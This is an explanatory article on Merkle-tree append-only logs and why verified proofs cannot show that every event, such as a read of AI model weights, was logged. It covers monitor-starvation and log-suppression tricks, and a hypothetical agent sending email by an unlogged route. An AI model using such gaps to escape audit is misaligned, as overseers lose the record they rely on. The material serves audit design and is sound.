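# Append-only logs prove that records were not altered, not that every event was recorded

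## How an append-only log works and what its proofs show

An append-only log is a list of records that grows only at its end, built so that outsiders can detect whether any entry has been changed or removed. Most such logs today use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in his 1979 doctoral thesis. The log's operator periodically publishes a short signed summary of the tree, and anyone who kept an earlier summary can check the current log against it without rereading the list. Web browsers use such logs to police the certificates that identify websites. *Transparency Logs*, an article on transparency.dev, a site for developers of these systems, mentions software releases and AI models among the newer uses.

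Suppose a company has trained a large AI model and stores its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in files on its servers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model, so the company keeps an access log. When a person or program opens one of the files, the storage software writes an entry with the account, the file, the time and the operation. The company shows the log to an outside auditor, who checks its proofs with her own software and finds them all valid. She then asks whether anyone has copied the weights.

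The proofs cover a list of records about files, not the files she is asking about. How much that list can help answer her question depends on who does what in such a system and on what a verified proof shows.

The writer is the party or program that determines what goes into the log, which here means the storage software and the people who configure it. The log operator stores the entries, builds the tree and signs the summaries. A monitor reads the entries and looks for ones that should not exist, such as a download by an account that had no reason to access the weights. A witness is an outside party that signs a summary after checking that it is consistent with the last one it saw. The company in the example is both writer and operator, which is common. IETF's *CLL* (2026), a draft specification for signed logs, assumes that the party that appends entries also signs the log's state, and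 requires only the witness to be a separate party.

"All proofs verify" is also ambiguous. An article on transparency.dev separates four things that people mean by verifying a log: checking that a given entry is in it, that the new version extends the old one, that all users see the same entries, and that the entries contain no sign of wrongdoing. The article warns that people often do some of these checks and believe they have done them all. The auditor's software has done the first two, which need only arithmetic, but not the others.

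### Hashes and a tree of eight entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a single log line or a whole library. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash, a property called collision resistance. A hash therefore works as a commitment. If a company gives an auditor the hash of a file today, it cannot pass off a different file as the original next month.

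A single hash of the whole log would already commit the company to its contents, but the auditor would have to hash the whole log again each time she wanted to check one line. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. Let the log hold eight entries, e1 to e8, let H be the hash function, and let the bar stand for joining two strings end to end:

```
h1    = H(0 | e1)            and so on up to h8
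h12   = H(1 | h1 | h2)       likewise h34, h56, h78
h1234 = H(1 | h12 | h34)     likewise h5678
R8    = H(1 | h1234 | h5678)

                      R8
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The digits in a hash's name identify the entries beneath that hash. The root, R8, depends on every character of every entry and on the order of the entries.

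The leading 0 and 1, which *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling prescribes for logs, prevent the company from passing off a fake entry as a real one. Without them, the company could join h1 and h2 into one string, present that string as a log entry, and produce a valid proof for it, because the string would hash to h12. With the prefixes, the hash function's input for an entry always differs from its input for an interior hash.

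The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two. The same specification splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, and repeats this inside each part. Six entries split into the first four and the last two, so the root at that size is R6 = H(1 | h1234 | h56). The number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree, so a verifier who knows the size knows where each hash belongs.

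The operator signs the size and the root together. This signed statement is a checkpoint, known in Certificate Transparency as a signed tree head. It is a few lines of text, and it is all the auditor has to keep between visits.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the auditor holds the checkpoint for size 8 and the company shows her entry 6, which records that an engineer's account read a weight file on a Tuesday evening. To prove that this entry is in the log, the company sends an inclusion proof of three hashes (h5, h78 and h1234), and she computes the rest herself.

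```
h6    = H(0 | e6)              from the entry she was shown
h56   = H(1 | h5 | h6)         h5 comes from the proof
h5678 = H(1 | h56 | h78)       h78 comes from the proof
R8    = H(1 | h1234 | h5678)   h1234 comes from the proof
```

If the last line equals the root in her checkpoint, the entry is in the log at position 6. She has not seen the other seven entries. If the company had altered one character of e6 before showing it to her, h6 and every line below it would have been different. To still arrive at R8, the company would need replacement hashes that lead from the altered entry to the same root, which means finding a collision.

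An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. A log of a billion entries has 30 levels, since two to the thirtieth power is about 1.07 billion. Its inclusion proofs are therefore at most 30 hashes long, or 960 bytes with SHA-256, while the leaf hashes alone would fill 32 gigabytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper from Rice University, Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million system events and got a proof of about 3 kilobytes for any randomly chosen event. The older design, a simple chain of hashes, would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or around 800 megabytes.

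### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is included under one root. It does not show whether that root belongs to the same history as the root the auditor last saw, so the operator also supplies a consistency proof.

Say she first visited when the log held six entries and kept the checkpoint with R6. The log now holds eight. The company sends her three hashes, h56, h78 and h1234, and she makes two computations with them:

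```
H(1 | h1234 | h56)                   must equal R6, which she kept
H(1 | h1234 | H(1 | h56 | h78))      must equal R8, the new root
```

The proof works because both lines use h1234 and h56. The company has to send the true values from her first visit, because no other pair would hash to R6 in the first line. The second line puts the same two values into the new tree. Together, h1234 and h56 commit to entries 1 to 6, so those entries are the same and in the same order in both versions. Only h78 is new, and it covers the two entries added since her first visit.

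If her old checkpoint had been for size 4, the proof would have needed only one hash. R4 is h1234, which she already holds, so the company would send h5678 and she would check that hashing the two together gives R8. A proof from size 7 would have needed four hashes. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound of the base-2 logarithm of the newer size, rounded up, plus one, which is 31 hashes for a billion entries.

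The auditor's software should replace the old checkpoint with the new one only after this check succeeds. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an explanation of the structure for programmers, describes a client that follows this rule. It stores one log size and one root, and stops with a conspicuous error if the server cannot prove that the latest version of the log extends the stored one.

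### Changing, deleting and inserting an old entry

The company now wants to get rid of entry 3, which records something embarrassing. The auditor still holds R6.

The company can rewrite entry 3, which changes h3 and therefore h34, h1234 and the root. When she asks for a consistency proof, the company can send the new h1234, but then her first computation no longer gives R6. If it sends the old h1234, the first computation succeeds but the second does not give the new root. No other value satisfies both computations. The company might instead leave the tree unchanged and show her the altered text. The consistency proof then holds, but the inclusion proof for entry 3 fails at its first step because the altered text does not hash to h3.

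Deleting entry 3 moves every later entry one place to the left, so the first six places now hold the old entries 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. These do not hash to R6, so the consistency check fails. Anyone who remembers entry 3 can also ask for an inclusion proof under the new root, which the company cannot provide. Inserting a new entry between entries 2 and 3 shifts the later entries to the right and also fails the consistency check.

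An operator can effectively delete an entry by withholding its text and keeping its hash. The proofs still verify because they need only hashes, but a monitor that downloads the full list will find the gap when it tries to recompute the root. Monitors can also find missing data this way without any sign of bad intent. In July 2025, Valenta told the certificate-logging community in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025) that one of Cloudflare's logs was missing some of its tiles, the blocks in which an operator publishes the tree. The Chrome team credited Andrew Ayer with the discovery, and Cloudflare withdrew its request to have that group of logs accepted while it looked for the cause.

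Even in an append-only log, the company can backdate new entries and rewrite recent ones without failing any check. It can add an entry at position 9 today and write last month's date in it. The tree fixes the entry's place in the order, not the date in its text, although a reader who kept the checkpoint for size 8 can tell that the entry was added after that checkpoint. The company can also rewrite entries 7 and 8 as often as it likes until someone outside has a checkpoint that covers them. R6 covers only the first six entries, so an auditor with no later checkpoint cannot detect these changes.

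### Two histories for two readers

The examples so far have involved one reader, but an operator with two readers can show each a different tree. This is called a split view, or a fork. Suppose the two trees share entries 1 to 6, so both are consistent with R6. In one tree, entry 7 records a contractor exporting the weights, and in the other it records a routine backup test. The company's own security team gets checkpoints from the first tree and the auditor gets them from the second. Both ask for inclusion and consistency proofs and receive valid ones.

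A split view is hard to maintain. Once the auditor has accepted a checkpoint from the second tree, every later checkpoint she sees must extend it, so the operator has to keep serving her the false branch indefinitely. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* lists ways this can fail: the victim connects through a different route, the victim compares notes with another client, or the server misidentifies which clients should get the false branch. If the two readers compare checkpoints of the same size, they find the operator's signature on two different roots, which the operator can disown only by claiming that someone stole its key. If the sizes differ, they ask for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, but none exists.

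The designers later became more cautious about how much reassurance this gives. In *Certificate Transparency*, the first specification of the public log system for web certificates, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) wrote that comparing roots and consistency proofs detects split views efficiently, so nobody need trust a log blindly. In the second version, Laurie and colleagues warn that an operator who shows inconsistent views can get round the auditing mechanisms, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party for the time being. The two statements are compatible because comparison does expose the fork, but only after two readers exchange checkpoints, and how they do so is outside the specification's scope.

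A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof between the two and signs the new checkpoint only if the proof verifies. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to establish that a log is append-only, but ruling out split views takes several, and readers must require signatures from some minimum number of them.

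Suppose there are 15 witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only if at least 10 have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 20 signatures in total, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness that has signed one branch refuses the other because no consistency proof connects them, so the operator would need at least five dishonest or compromised witnesses. In general, if readers require signatures from k of n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign both checkpoints.

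Transparency.dev reports that fifteen dedicated witness devices are deployed, each held by a separate custodian. This count somewhat overstates their independence, since one team developed and supports all of the devices, and the article itself calls for more organisations to run their own witnesses. Some do, including IPng Networks, whose *Certificate Transparency* page lists witnesses that the firm offers to other developers as a courtesy, including a testing and a staging instance.

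Witnesses check that a log has only been appended to, but they do not read its entries, so they would sign a checkpoint even if the entries were nonsense. Monitors do read the entries, but the operator can keep them from seeing new ones. A 2021 working note from Sigsum, a project that designs such logs, describes how. The operator shows the witnesses every checkpoint but keeps giving the monitor an old one, or updates it very slowly. An attacker then adds a malicious entry. Anyone relying on the log accepts it because it has a valid inclusion proof under a properly witnessed checkpoint, while the monitor learns of it late or never. All the signatures are genuine and no two checkpoints conflict, so they provide no evidence of misconduct. One remedy in the note is to put a time in each checkpoint and have witnesses verify that it is roughly correct, so that a monitor can notice when it is receiving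 old checkpoints. Witness signatures in current formats carry a timestamp.

### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs depend on the hash function. Dowling, Günther and colleagues, in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, defined three ways a malicious operator could cheat: presenting two different lists of entries under one root, producing an inclusion proof for an entry that is not in the list, and producing a consistency proof between two lists when the shorter is not the beginning of the longer. They proved that an operator who managed any of the three would have found a collision in the hash function.

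In the simple case of two different lists with the same length and the same root, comparing their trees from the root down always finds a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If the pairs of hashes just below the root differ, they are a collision, because both pairs hash to the same root. If the pairs match, the comparison moves down to a half in which the entries differ and repeats. If it finds no collision on the way, it ends at two different entries with the same leaf hash, which is also a collision. Dowling and colleagues also showed that a malicious monitor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry the operator had promised to include. That result relies on unforgeable signatures as well. Their model excludes threats in which a party merely fails to act.

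Hash functions can become insecure as attacks improve. SHA-1 was considered secure in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce collisions for it. A log that must serve as evidence for decades needs a plan for moving to a new hash function, though nothing currently suggests that SHA-256 is close to being broken.

The other assumption, that somebody outside the company kept an earlier checkpoint, is more likely to fail in the auditor's case. If her visit is the first time an outsider sees a checkpoint, the company could have written the entire log the night before. Every inclusion proof would verify, and so would consistency proofs between any "old" checkpoints the company signed that same night. Crosby and Wallach argue that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a particular commitment can tamper with whatever it covers, and they conclude that every commitment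 must have some chance of being audited. In their protocol, the clients who submit events immediately pass the resulting commitments to auditors, and the design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor.

### Where the design came from

The idea of checking a record-keeper against records that other people hold is older than the tree-shaped log. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta asked how to date a digital document so that not even the dating service could falsify the date later. In their main scheme, the service includes a hash of earlier certificates in each new one. To backdate a document, the service would have to fit it between certificates that other customers already hold.

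Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied a related technique to audit logs in a 1999 paper. They considered a computer that works correctly until an intruder takes it over. The machine seals each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to produce the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key. He can write whatever he likes from then on, but he cannot recover the earlier keys to forge the seals on entries from before the break-in. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. The entries also form a chain, in which each new commitment is the hash of the previous commitment together with the new entry. Crosby and Wallach credit this construction to Kelsey and Schneier in the slides for their talk.

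Forward integrity suits a company worried about outside intruders. It is less useful to an auditor who suspects the company itself might alter the log, because there may never have been an honest period to protect. Crosby and Wallach designed for this case. They never trust the operator, and they trust clients only while those clients are submitting an event. Auditing therefore has to be continuous, which is slow with a hash chain because checking two commitments against each other means going through every event between them. They instead arranged the events in a history tree, a Merkle tree that can reproduce its own earlier versions, and obtained short proofs for both kinds of check. Their prototype took in 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. Certificate Transparency adopted essentially the same tree but handles sizes that are not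 powers of two differently.

An auditor of weight accesses may want to see only the entries that record a download. In an ordinary log, the operator can run this search but cannot prove that it returned every match, so transparency.dev tells monitors to download every entry at least once. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 design allows such a proof, through a feature that did not become standard. It attaches a flag to each entry and carries it up the tree, so that an interior hash bears the flag if anything beneath it does. If entries 3 and 7 are the only downloads among the eight, the operator returns those two, along with unflagged hashes for the rest. The unflagged hashes h12 and h56 show that nothing under them matches, provided that each entry got the right flag when it was added.

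### What valid proofs establish

Grant a sound hash function, a signing key that only the operator holds, and an earlier checkpoint in outside hands. The checks on the company's access log then establish the following, all of it about entries that somebody has already put in the list:

- A valid inclusion proof establishes that an entry with exactly these characters stands at the stated position in the list to which the root commits.
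- A valid consistency proof between a checkpoint of size m and a later one of size n establishes that the first m entries of the longer list are the entries of the shorter one, unaltered and in the same order, with none removed and none inserted among them.
- If a monitor downloads all the entries and its recomputed root matches the checkpoint, it holds every entry in that version of the log.
- A valid signature by the operator establishes that the operator issued that size and that root. Two such signatures on different roots of the same size prove a split view.
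- Signatures from enough honest witnesses establish that no other reader who insists on the same minimum can hold a conflicting history up to that size.

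## Why a log that passes every check can still lack events

Suppose the auditor now downloads every entry in the company's access log, recomputes the root, and finds that it matches the value in her checkpoint. She finds no entry for a read of the weights by an account that had no reason to read them. She can conclude that no such account read the weights only if every read was logged, and none of the proofs show that.

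A log is complete if it has an entry for every event. Developers also use "complete" in two weaker senses, to mean that the log kept every submitted entry or that a search returned every matching entry. Suppose people and programs read the weight files nine times in March, but the auditor finds only eight reads. The log's operator may have discarded an entry, or kept all nine but left one out of the search results. Or the storage software may never have submitted an entry for the ninth read. A well-designed log lets the auditor detect the first two problems, but no log can by itself reveal a read that was never submitted.

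### Discarded entries and incomplete search results

Submitters can protect themselves against an operator who discards entries. In Crosby and Wallach's protocol, once a client has given an auditor the commitment for its event, the operator cannot hide the event without detection, even if the client later helps the operator. A signed receipt covers the time between the operator accepting an entry and adding it to the tree. Hicks (2023) reports in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, that earlier researchers proved that Certificate Transparency provides evidence against an operator who promises to include an entry and does not.

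These checks protect a submitter from an operator. In the auditor's case, one company is both, so nobody outside it holds a receipt. The company has no reason to discard entries when it can avoid writing them. Crosby and Wallach write at the start of their paper that insiders may want to tamper with the recorded history or to act without any logging at all. They use proofs to detect tampering, but rely on clients to submit events correctly.

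An auditor can also detect incomplete search results. The flags that Crosby and Wallach carry up the tree are one case of a more general method, in which each interior hash commits to a summary of the entries beneath it. The summary could be the largest payment in a bank's log, or the size of the largest read in an access log. When the auditor asks for all reads above 100 gigabytes, the operator may leave out a branch only if its maximum is 100 gigabytes or less, and the auditor can check this for every omitted branch. For keyword searches, Crosby and Wallach suggest a compact filter that can produce false matches but never misses a true one. The designers have to choose the summaries when they create the log, so the auditor cannot ask for a new kind of proven search afterwards.

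An operator can prove that an item is absent from a list if the list is in a known order. Suppose it holds account names alphabetically, with "baker" at position 2 and "dietz" at position 3. Two inclusion proofs show that the names are adjacent, so "carter" cannot be in the list. In a prefix tree, the name determines the position of the leaf, so a reader does not have to trust the operator to have sorted the list correctly. According to Hicks, a tree that grows in order of time has short proofs that it only grew, but the proof for looking up a particular item grows in proportion to the log. A prefix tree has the opposite tradeoff, with short proofs for lookups and long proofs that it only grew.

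Another paper by Crosby and Wallach (2009) covers authenticated dictionaries, which let an untrusted server prove to readers that an item is or is not in a set. More recently, Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* makes an existing log searchable. Like the index at the back of a book, it maps search terms to positions in the log, and users can verify both the search results and the construction of the index. A website's owner could use it to list all the certificates in a log that name the site.

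With tools like these, the company could prove to the auditor that the access log has no entry for carter's account. That would still be true if carter had copied the weights by a route that writes no entries. In each of these designs, the operator computes the root, the summaries and the index from the entries it received, so a read that nobody submitted does not affect them. In an authenticated dictionary, the set's author attaches data that prevents the server from misrepresenting the contents, but the author alone decides what those contents are.

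### Two histories with the same records

The general argument has two premises:

1. Everything the auditor checks is either an entry that the writer submitted or a root, signature or proof computed over such entries.
2. A harmful read of the weights could take place without changing any of this.

If a harmful read was never recorded, the log contains the same data as if the read had not happened. The checks give the same result on the same data, so passing them cannot show that the read did not happen.

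A log that passes every check may well be complete, but the auditor would have to learn that from something other than the proofs. A longer hash or another witness would not help, because it only strengthens the protection of entries already in the log. Events can be missing even if the company is honest. If an administrator turns on logging for one way of reading the files but forgets another, the log looks the same whether or not anyone used the second way.

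*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* opens with the concern that an operator might gain by leaving records out of its log. Its answer is that a client can demand proof that a specific record is present. This works for someone who already has the record, such as a programmer looking up a software release she has just downloaded, but the auditor does not know which read to ask about. The four checks that transparency.dev distinguishes have the same limit, because none of them tests whether an event went unrecorded.

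*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a hash-chained log for AI-assisted work such as auditing and credit decisions. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 randomised trials, 500 of each kind, and verification flagged every one. The paper states that this result follows from the construction, and that the design assumes honest recording at the moment of capture. The perfect score can mislead because the trials tested only changes made after recording. If Nakrani had added 500 trials in which the software failed to record an event, verification would have passed all 500, because each chain would have been intact.

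### Zhao's proof

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) formalizes the argument. The chapter examines companies' claims about AI agents, such as the claim that a person approves every email an agent sends outside the firm. The same reasoning applies to the claim that every read of the weights in March had an approval.

The model has two kinds of record-keeper. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions it took, but it never records actions it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records left behind. An auditor applies a rule to the records to reach one of three verdicts on the claim: supported,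 contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it gives "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

Consider two worlds for the company's log:

```
           what happened                    what the log holds     claim
World 1    reads a and b, both approved     a, b                   true
World 2    reads a and b, both approved,
           and read c, not approved         a, b                   false
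```

The log contains the same records in both worlds, so a rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, which leaves "undecidable". This argument is the full proof of Zhao's same-records lemma.

A corollary extends the lemma from one pair of worlds to all worlds. If, in every world, another violation could have happened without changing the independent records that the rule reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". That answer is wrong if the claim is already false. If the claim is true, there is another possible world with one more violation, which the audited party omits from its records. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma rules out "supported". The corollary covers every rule that reads only the audited party's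 own records.

Another corollary is that, under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints over the audited party's entries cannot justify "supported". The omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint that covers them, so everything still verifies. Witnesses therefore cannot help in the company's case, because they sign checkpoints of the list the company chose to submit. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications.

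Refuting a claim is usually easier than supporting it. If the company claims that no contractor downloaded the weights in March, one authentic entry recording a contractor's download refutes the claim, but even a million entries recording other people's downloads do not support it. Refutation can also depend on a complete log. Zhao's result covers this harder case, in which the violation is an action that nobody permitted. The auditor then needs both a record of the action and a log of permissions that is complete for the period, because otherwise the permission might exist but be missing from the log.

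The chapter gives an invented teaching example in which an agent's log is signed, hash-chained and passes verification. The log records three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. The auditor still knows that the email exists, which she could not have learned from the signed log alone.

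Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic. Real gateways lose records, and their administrators are often colleagues of the people under audit. The model also assumes that the audited party never invents an action. This is reasonable for a company, which has little to gain from incriminating itself, but less so for an employee who wants to frame another. If such an employee can write entries, a single entry no longer refutes a claim with certainty. Zhao also leaves out sampling and materiality, which financial auditors use to reach conclusions without certainty. The corollaries give only necessary conditions, and an independent record is not enough if some actions can avoid it too.

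### Which faults other machines can detect

Researchers in distributed computing had reached a similar result much earlier. In *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), Haeberlen and Kuznetsov asked which kinds of misbehaviour the correct machines in a network can detect if they pool everything they know. Each machine is supposed to follow a given algorithm. It exchanges authenticated messages with the others and has a local terminal whose inputs and outputs no other machine can observe. The only evidence the machines can share is proof that a machine sent or received a message.

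They sort all faults into four classes:

| Class | Situation of the correct machines | Can they detect the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Some machines sent messages that no correct machine would have sent | Yes |
| Omission | Some machines failed to send a message they were required to send | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Some machine is faulty, but it may not be among the suspects | No |
| Non-observable | Everything they know fits a history in which every machine behaved correctly | No |

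For the non-observable class, the proof constructs two runs of the network, one in which every machine is correct and one in which the fault occurs. The machines that are correct in both runs receive the same messages in each, so they cannot accuse a machine in the second run without also falsely accusing one in the first. The proof of Zhao's lemma uses the same step.

Machines can detect omissions, but Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use that word for a missing message that other machines have evidence was due, so not every missing log entry qualifies. Suppose a server must send the log an entry for every read. If a properly working machine requests a weight file, receives it, and no entry follows, that machine can show that an entry was due. If an engineer instead copies the file from the server to an attached disk, no other machine has received a message that would make an entry due. The messages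 on the network are consistent with nobody having read the file, so the fault is non-observable. The fault is also non-observable when the requests come from a thief's own machine, because the thief will not hand over the messages it received.

Omissions are also harder to prove than commissions, even where other machines can detect them. If a machine sends two contradictory signed messages, those messages prove the fault. A missing message may only be late, so there is no self-contained proof of an omission, and suspicion can always turn out to be groundless. Detecting omissions therefore takes more messages. In a large enough network with at most three faulty machines, it takes 13 messages for every message of the original algorithm in the worst case, compared with 5 for detecting commissions. These results may not apply to systems with better timing guarantees or other kinds of evidence.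 For example, if there is a known limit on how long a message can take, silence beyond that limit proves an omission.

### How financial auditors look for missing records

Financial auditors face the same problem. ISA 315, the international auditing standard on assessing the risk of misstatements, distinguishes between occurrence and completeness in a company's accounts. In the wording reproduced by ACCA, an accountancy body, occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events "have occurred". Completeness means that everything that should have been recorded has been. A company violates occurrence by inflating its sales and completeness by hiding its debts.

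*Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian auditing standards board (AUASB), describes testing the two claims in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor may pick items from the accounts and look for supporting evidence. To test completeness, she may pick items that she expects to find in the accounts and check whether they are there. For instance, a warehouse's delivery slips can reveal a sale that nobody entered.

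Everything the weight auditor has done so far starts from the log. She can take an entry and ask the engineer whether he read the file that Tuesday, which tests occurrence, or whether the recorded event happened. The Merkle proofs do not establish occurrence either, because an operator can append a record of something that never happened. Checking 10,000 entries this way instead of 100 would not help her find a missing one. According to the Australian guidance, doing more of any procedure is appropriate only if the procedure is relevant to the risk.

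To find missing reads, a verifier needs a list of the reads that should be in the log, and that list cannot come from the log itself. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines what such a list requires for automated actions. Someone must declare in advance which events require a record, what that record is, who must produce it, and by when. The verifier also needs reason to believe that she knows of every event that triggered such a duty. The paper's best verdict is therefore "complete within scope", which holds only relative to that declaration and the other assumptions.

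Wu and Zhang also distinguish three statements that people easily confuse when a record is missing. The first is that a search returned no matching record, though one may exist where the search did not reach. The second is stronger: no matching record exists anywhere the verifier can look. To establish this, she must show that she has looked everywhere. The third is that no matching record reached her by the deadline, which she can show only with a history of what arrived and when. All three statements are about records, and Wu and Zhang expressly forbid inferring from a missing record that the event that should have triggered it did not happen. The auditor was tempted to make this inference.

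Accounting offers another approach when no outside list exists. For revenue, the Australian guidance suggests that testing a company's controls may be the best response to the risk of incomplete records, while direct checks of transactions may suit the risk of invented ones. It requires tests of controls when direct checks alone cannot provide enough evidence, as can happen when transactions leave no documentation outside the computer system. Reads of weight files often leave no such documentation. The auditor would then check whether the storage system can release a file without writing an entry.

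Financial auditors can also ask outsiders for evidence that something does not exist. AUASB mentions asking a company's business partners to confirm that there is no secret side agreement. It adds that replies are less reliable when the outsider lacks knowledge, willingness or objectivity. A customer knows what it has agreed to and often has no reason to hide it, but when model weights are stolen, the other party is the thief, who has a reason to hide the theft.

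### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and signatures at the source

Engineers often object that three techniques can make gaps in a log detectable, and each technique does catch important problems.

Sequence numbers are the oldest check for missing entries. The writer numbers its entries, and if 43 follows 41, an entry is missing. RFC 5848, a standard for signing the messages that computers send to a central log, uses this method. It detects messages that were lost on the network or that someone removed between the sender and the reader. But the counter advances only when the writer adds an entry. If a read takes a path that no software logs, the next logged read gets the next number, so the sequence shows no gap. Wu and Zhang write that the standard can help establish a gap in transport but does not specify which events must produce a message.

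Sequence numbers also don't reveal entries missing from the end of the list unless the reader knows how far the numbering has gone. If the operator withholds everything after entry 42, she sees no gap. She would also miss an entire numbered stream from a second server she has never heard of. A Merkle tree already gives every entry a position, and a reader with a recent checkpoint knows the log's size, so sequence numbers mainly help detect entries lost between the writer and the log. A counter on a storage device would be more useful if it rose with every read instead of every entry and the company could not reset it, because it would provide a separate, crude record of reads.

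A heartbeat is an entry that the writer makes on a fixed schedule, say once a minute, even if nothing has happened. If heartbeats stop, the logging has stopped or the connection has failed. This catches an intruder who kills the logging program before copying a file, as well as ordinary breakdowns, which are more common. It works because outsiders know when each heartbeat is due. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov explain that silence establishes a fault when processing and transmission times have known limits. But outsiders don't know when to expect a read of the weights, so an hour with heartbeats and no logged reads looks the same whether nobody read the weights or somebody read them without being logged.

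Even if a logging program writes a heartbeat entry every minute to show that it is running, an intruder may be able to stop it briefly without missing a heartbeat. Copying one terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes at least 800 seconds, and stopping the program for that long would miss 13 heartbeats. But if the storage software writes its entry when someone opens a file, the intruder has to suppress only that entry, and a pause of a few seconds between two heartbeats is enough. Shorter intervals make this harder, but they don't help against an intruder who controls the logging program, since he can keep the heartbeats going and drop whichever entries he chooses.

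Some designs make each heartbeat carry a count, such as "no reads since the last entry". The writer supplies the count, so it gives the auditor no new way to detect an omission. But a writer who omits an event must then sign a false count, which could matter in court if the omission is discovered by other means.

With signing at the source, the device that performs the read signs each entry, instead of the log operator. It uses a key inside its hardware and signs before anyone else handles the entry, so people who handle the log later can't alter or invent entries. If the signed entries also carry sequence numbers, a reader can detect any that were dropped before the last one the reader holds. But signature checks can't show that a read took place if the device did not sign it, because there is nothing to verify. Zhao makes the same point in response to the claim that a signed, tamper-evident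 log is enough.

Together, the three techniques protect an entry from the moment the device creates it and make a prolonged shutdown of logging visible. The log can still lack a read that never passed through the signing device, or one for which the device failed to create an entry. Whether either can happen depends on how the company built its storage system, and the auditor cannot find that out by examining entries.

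### Ways around the argument

The argument needs both of its premises, and designers can make one of them false in three ways.

Premise 2 concerns unlogged events that do harm, such as a harmful read. Relying parties can make unlogged results useless. If an object has no use until a relying party accepts it, and every relying party first demands proof that it was logged, nobody gains by skipping the log. The log may still lack events, but not the ones people worry about. Browsers treat web certificates roughly this way.

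Designers can make the logged path unavoidable, so that no read can happen without changing the records. This also defeats premise 2, but the auditor then has to examine every route to the data in the storage system, including routes that exist only for repairs, because overlooking a single one is enough to restore the premise.

An auditor can also obtain a second record of the same events from a party that the writer does not control. Premise 1 is then false, because the auditor no longer depends on the writer alone. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway's log was such a record, but it showed the fourth email only because that email passed through the gateway. If someone had photographed the document and sent the picture from a private phone, neither log would have contained an entry.

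## How browsers keep unlogged certificates out of use

Nobody has a complete list of website certificates. Most browsers instead require each certificate to come with evidence that it was submitted to a public log. The logs, the evidence and the rules for checking it make up Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority can still sign a certificate secretly, but most browsers will reject it.

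### What a web certificate does

A browser that opens an encrypted connection to google.com needs Google's public key. If it accepted whatever key came back, anyone who intercepted the traffic could send their own key. A certificate ties a public key to a domain name. It carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation whose job is to check that the applicant controls the domain. The website keeps the matching private key secret and uses it in each new connection to prove that the certificate is its own.

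Browsers come with a list of root certificates belonging to authorities that the browser maker trusts. A root authority usually certifies an intermediate authority, which signs website certificates. The browser follows the signatures up to a root on its list. In general, any of these authorities can sign a certificate for any domain, so Google's visitors depend on authorities that Google has never dealt with. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, put the number of root authorities in the hundreds and call each one a single point of failure.

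An attacker with a false certificate for google.com and a way to redirect traffic can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by answering in Google's place. The victim's browser shows a normal secure connection while the attacker reads the password, and the attacker may pass the traffic on to the real Google so that nothing seems wrong. Google has no direct way to notice the false certificate, because an authority can sign one without contacting the domain's owner.

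### What DigiNotar's records left out

In August 2011 an attacker used a false certificate against roughly 300,000 internet users, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a certificate authority in the Netherlands that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network through its web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that ran the certificate software on 1 July, and issued the first false certificates on 10 July. On 19 July a routine test found certificates that did not match the administrative records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could identify, and by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the incident.

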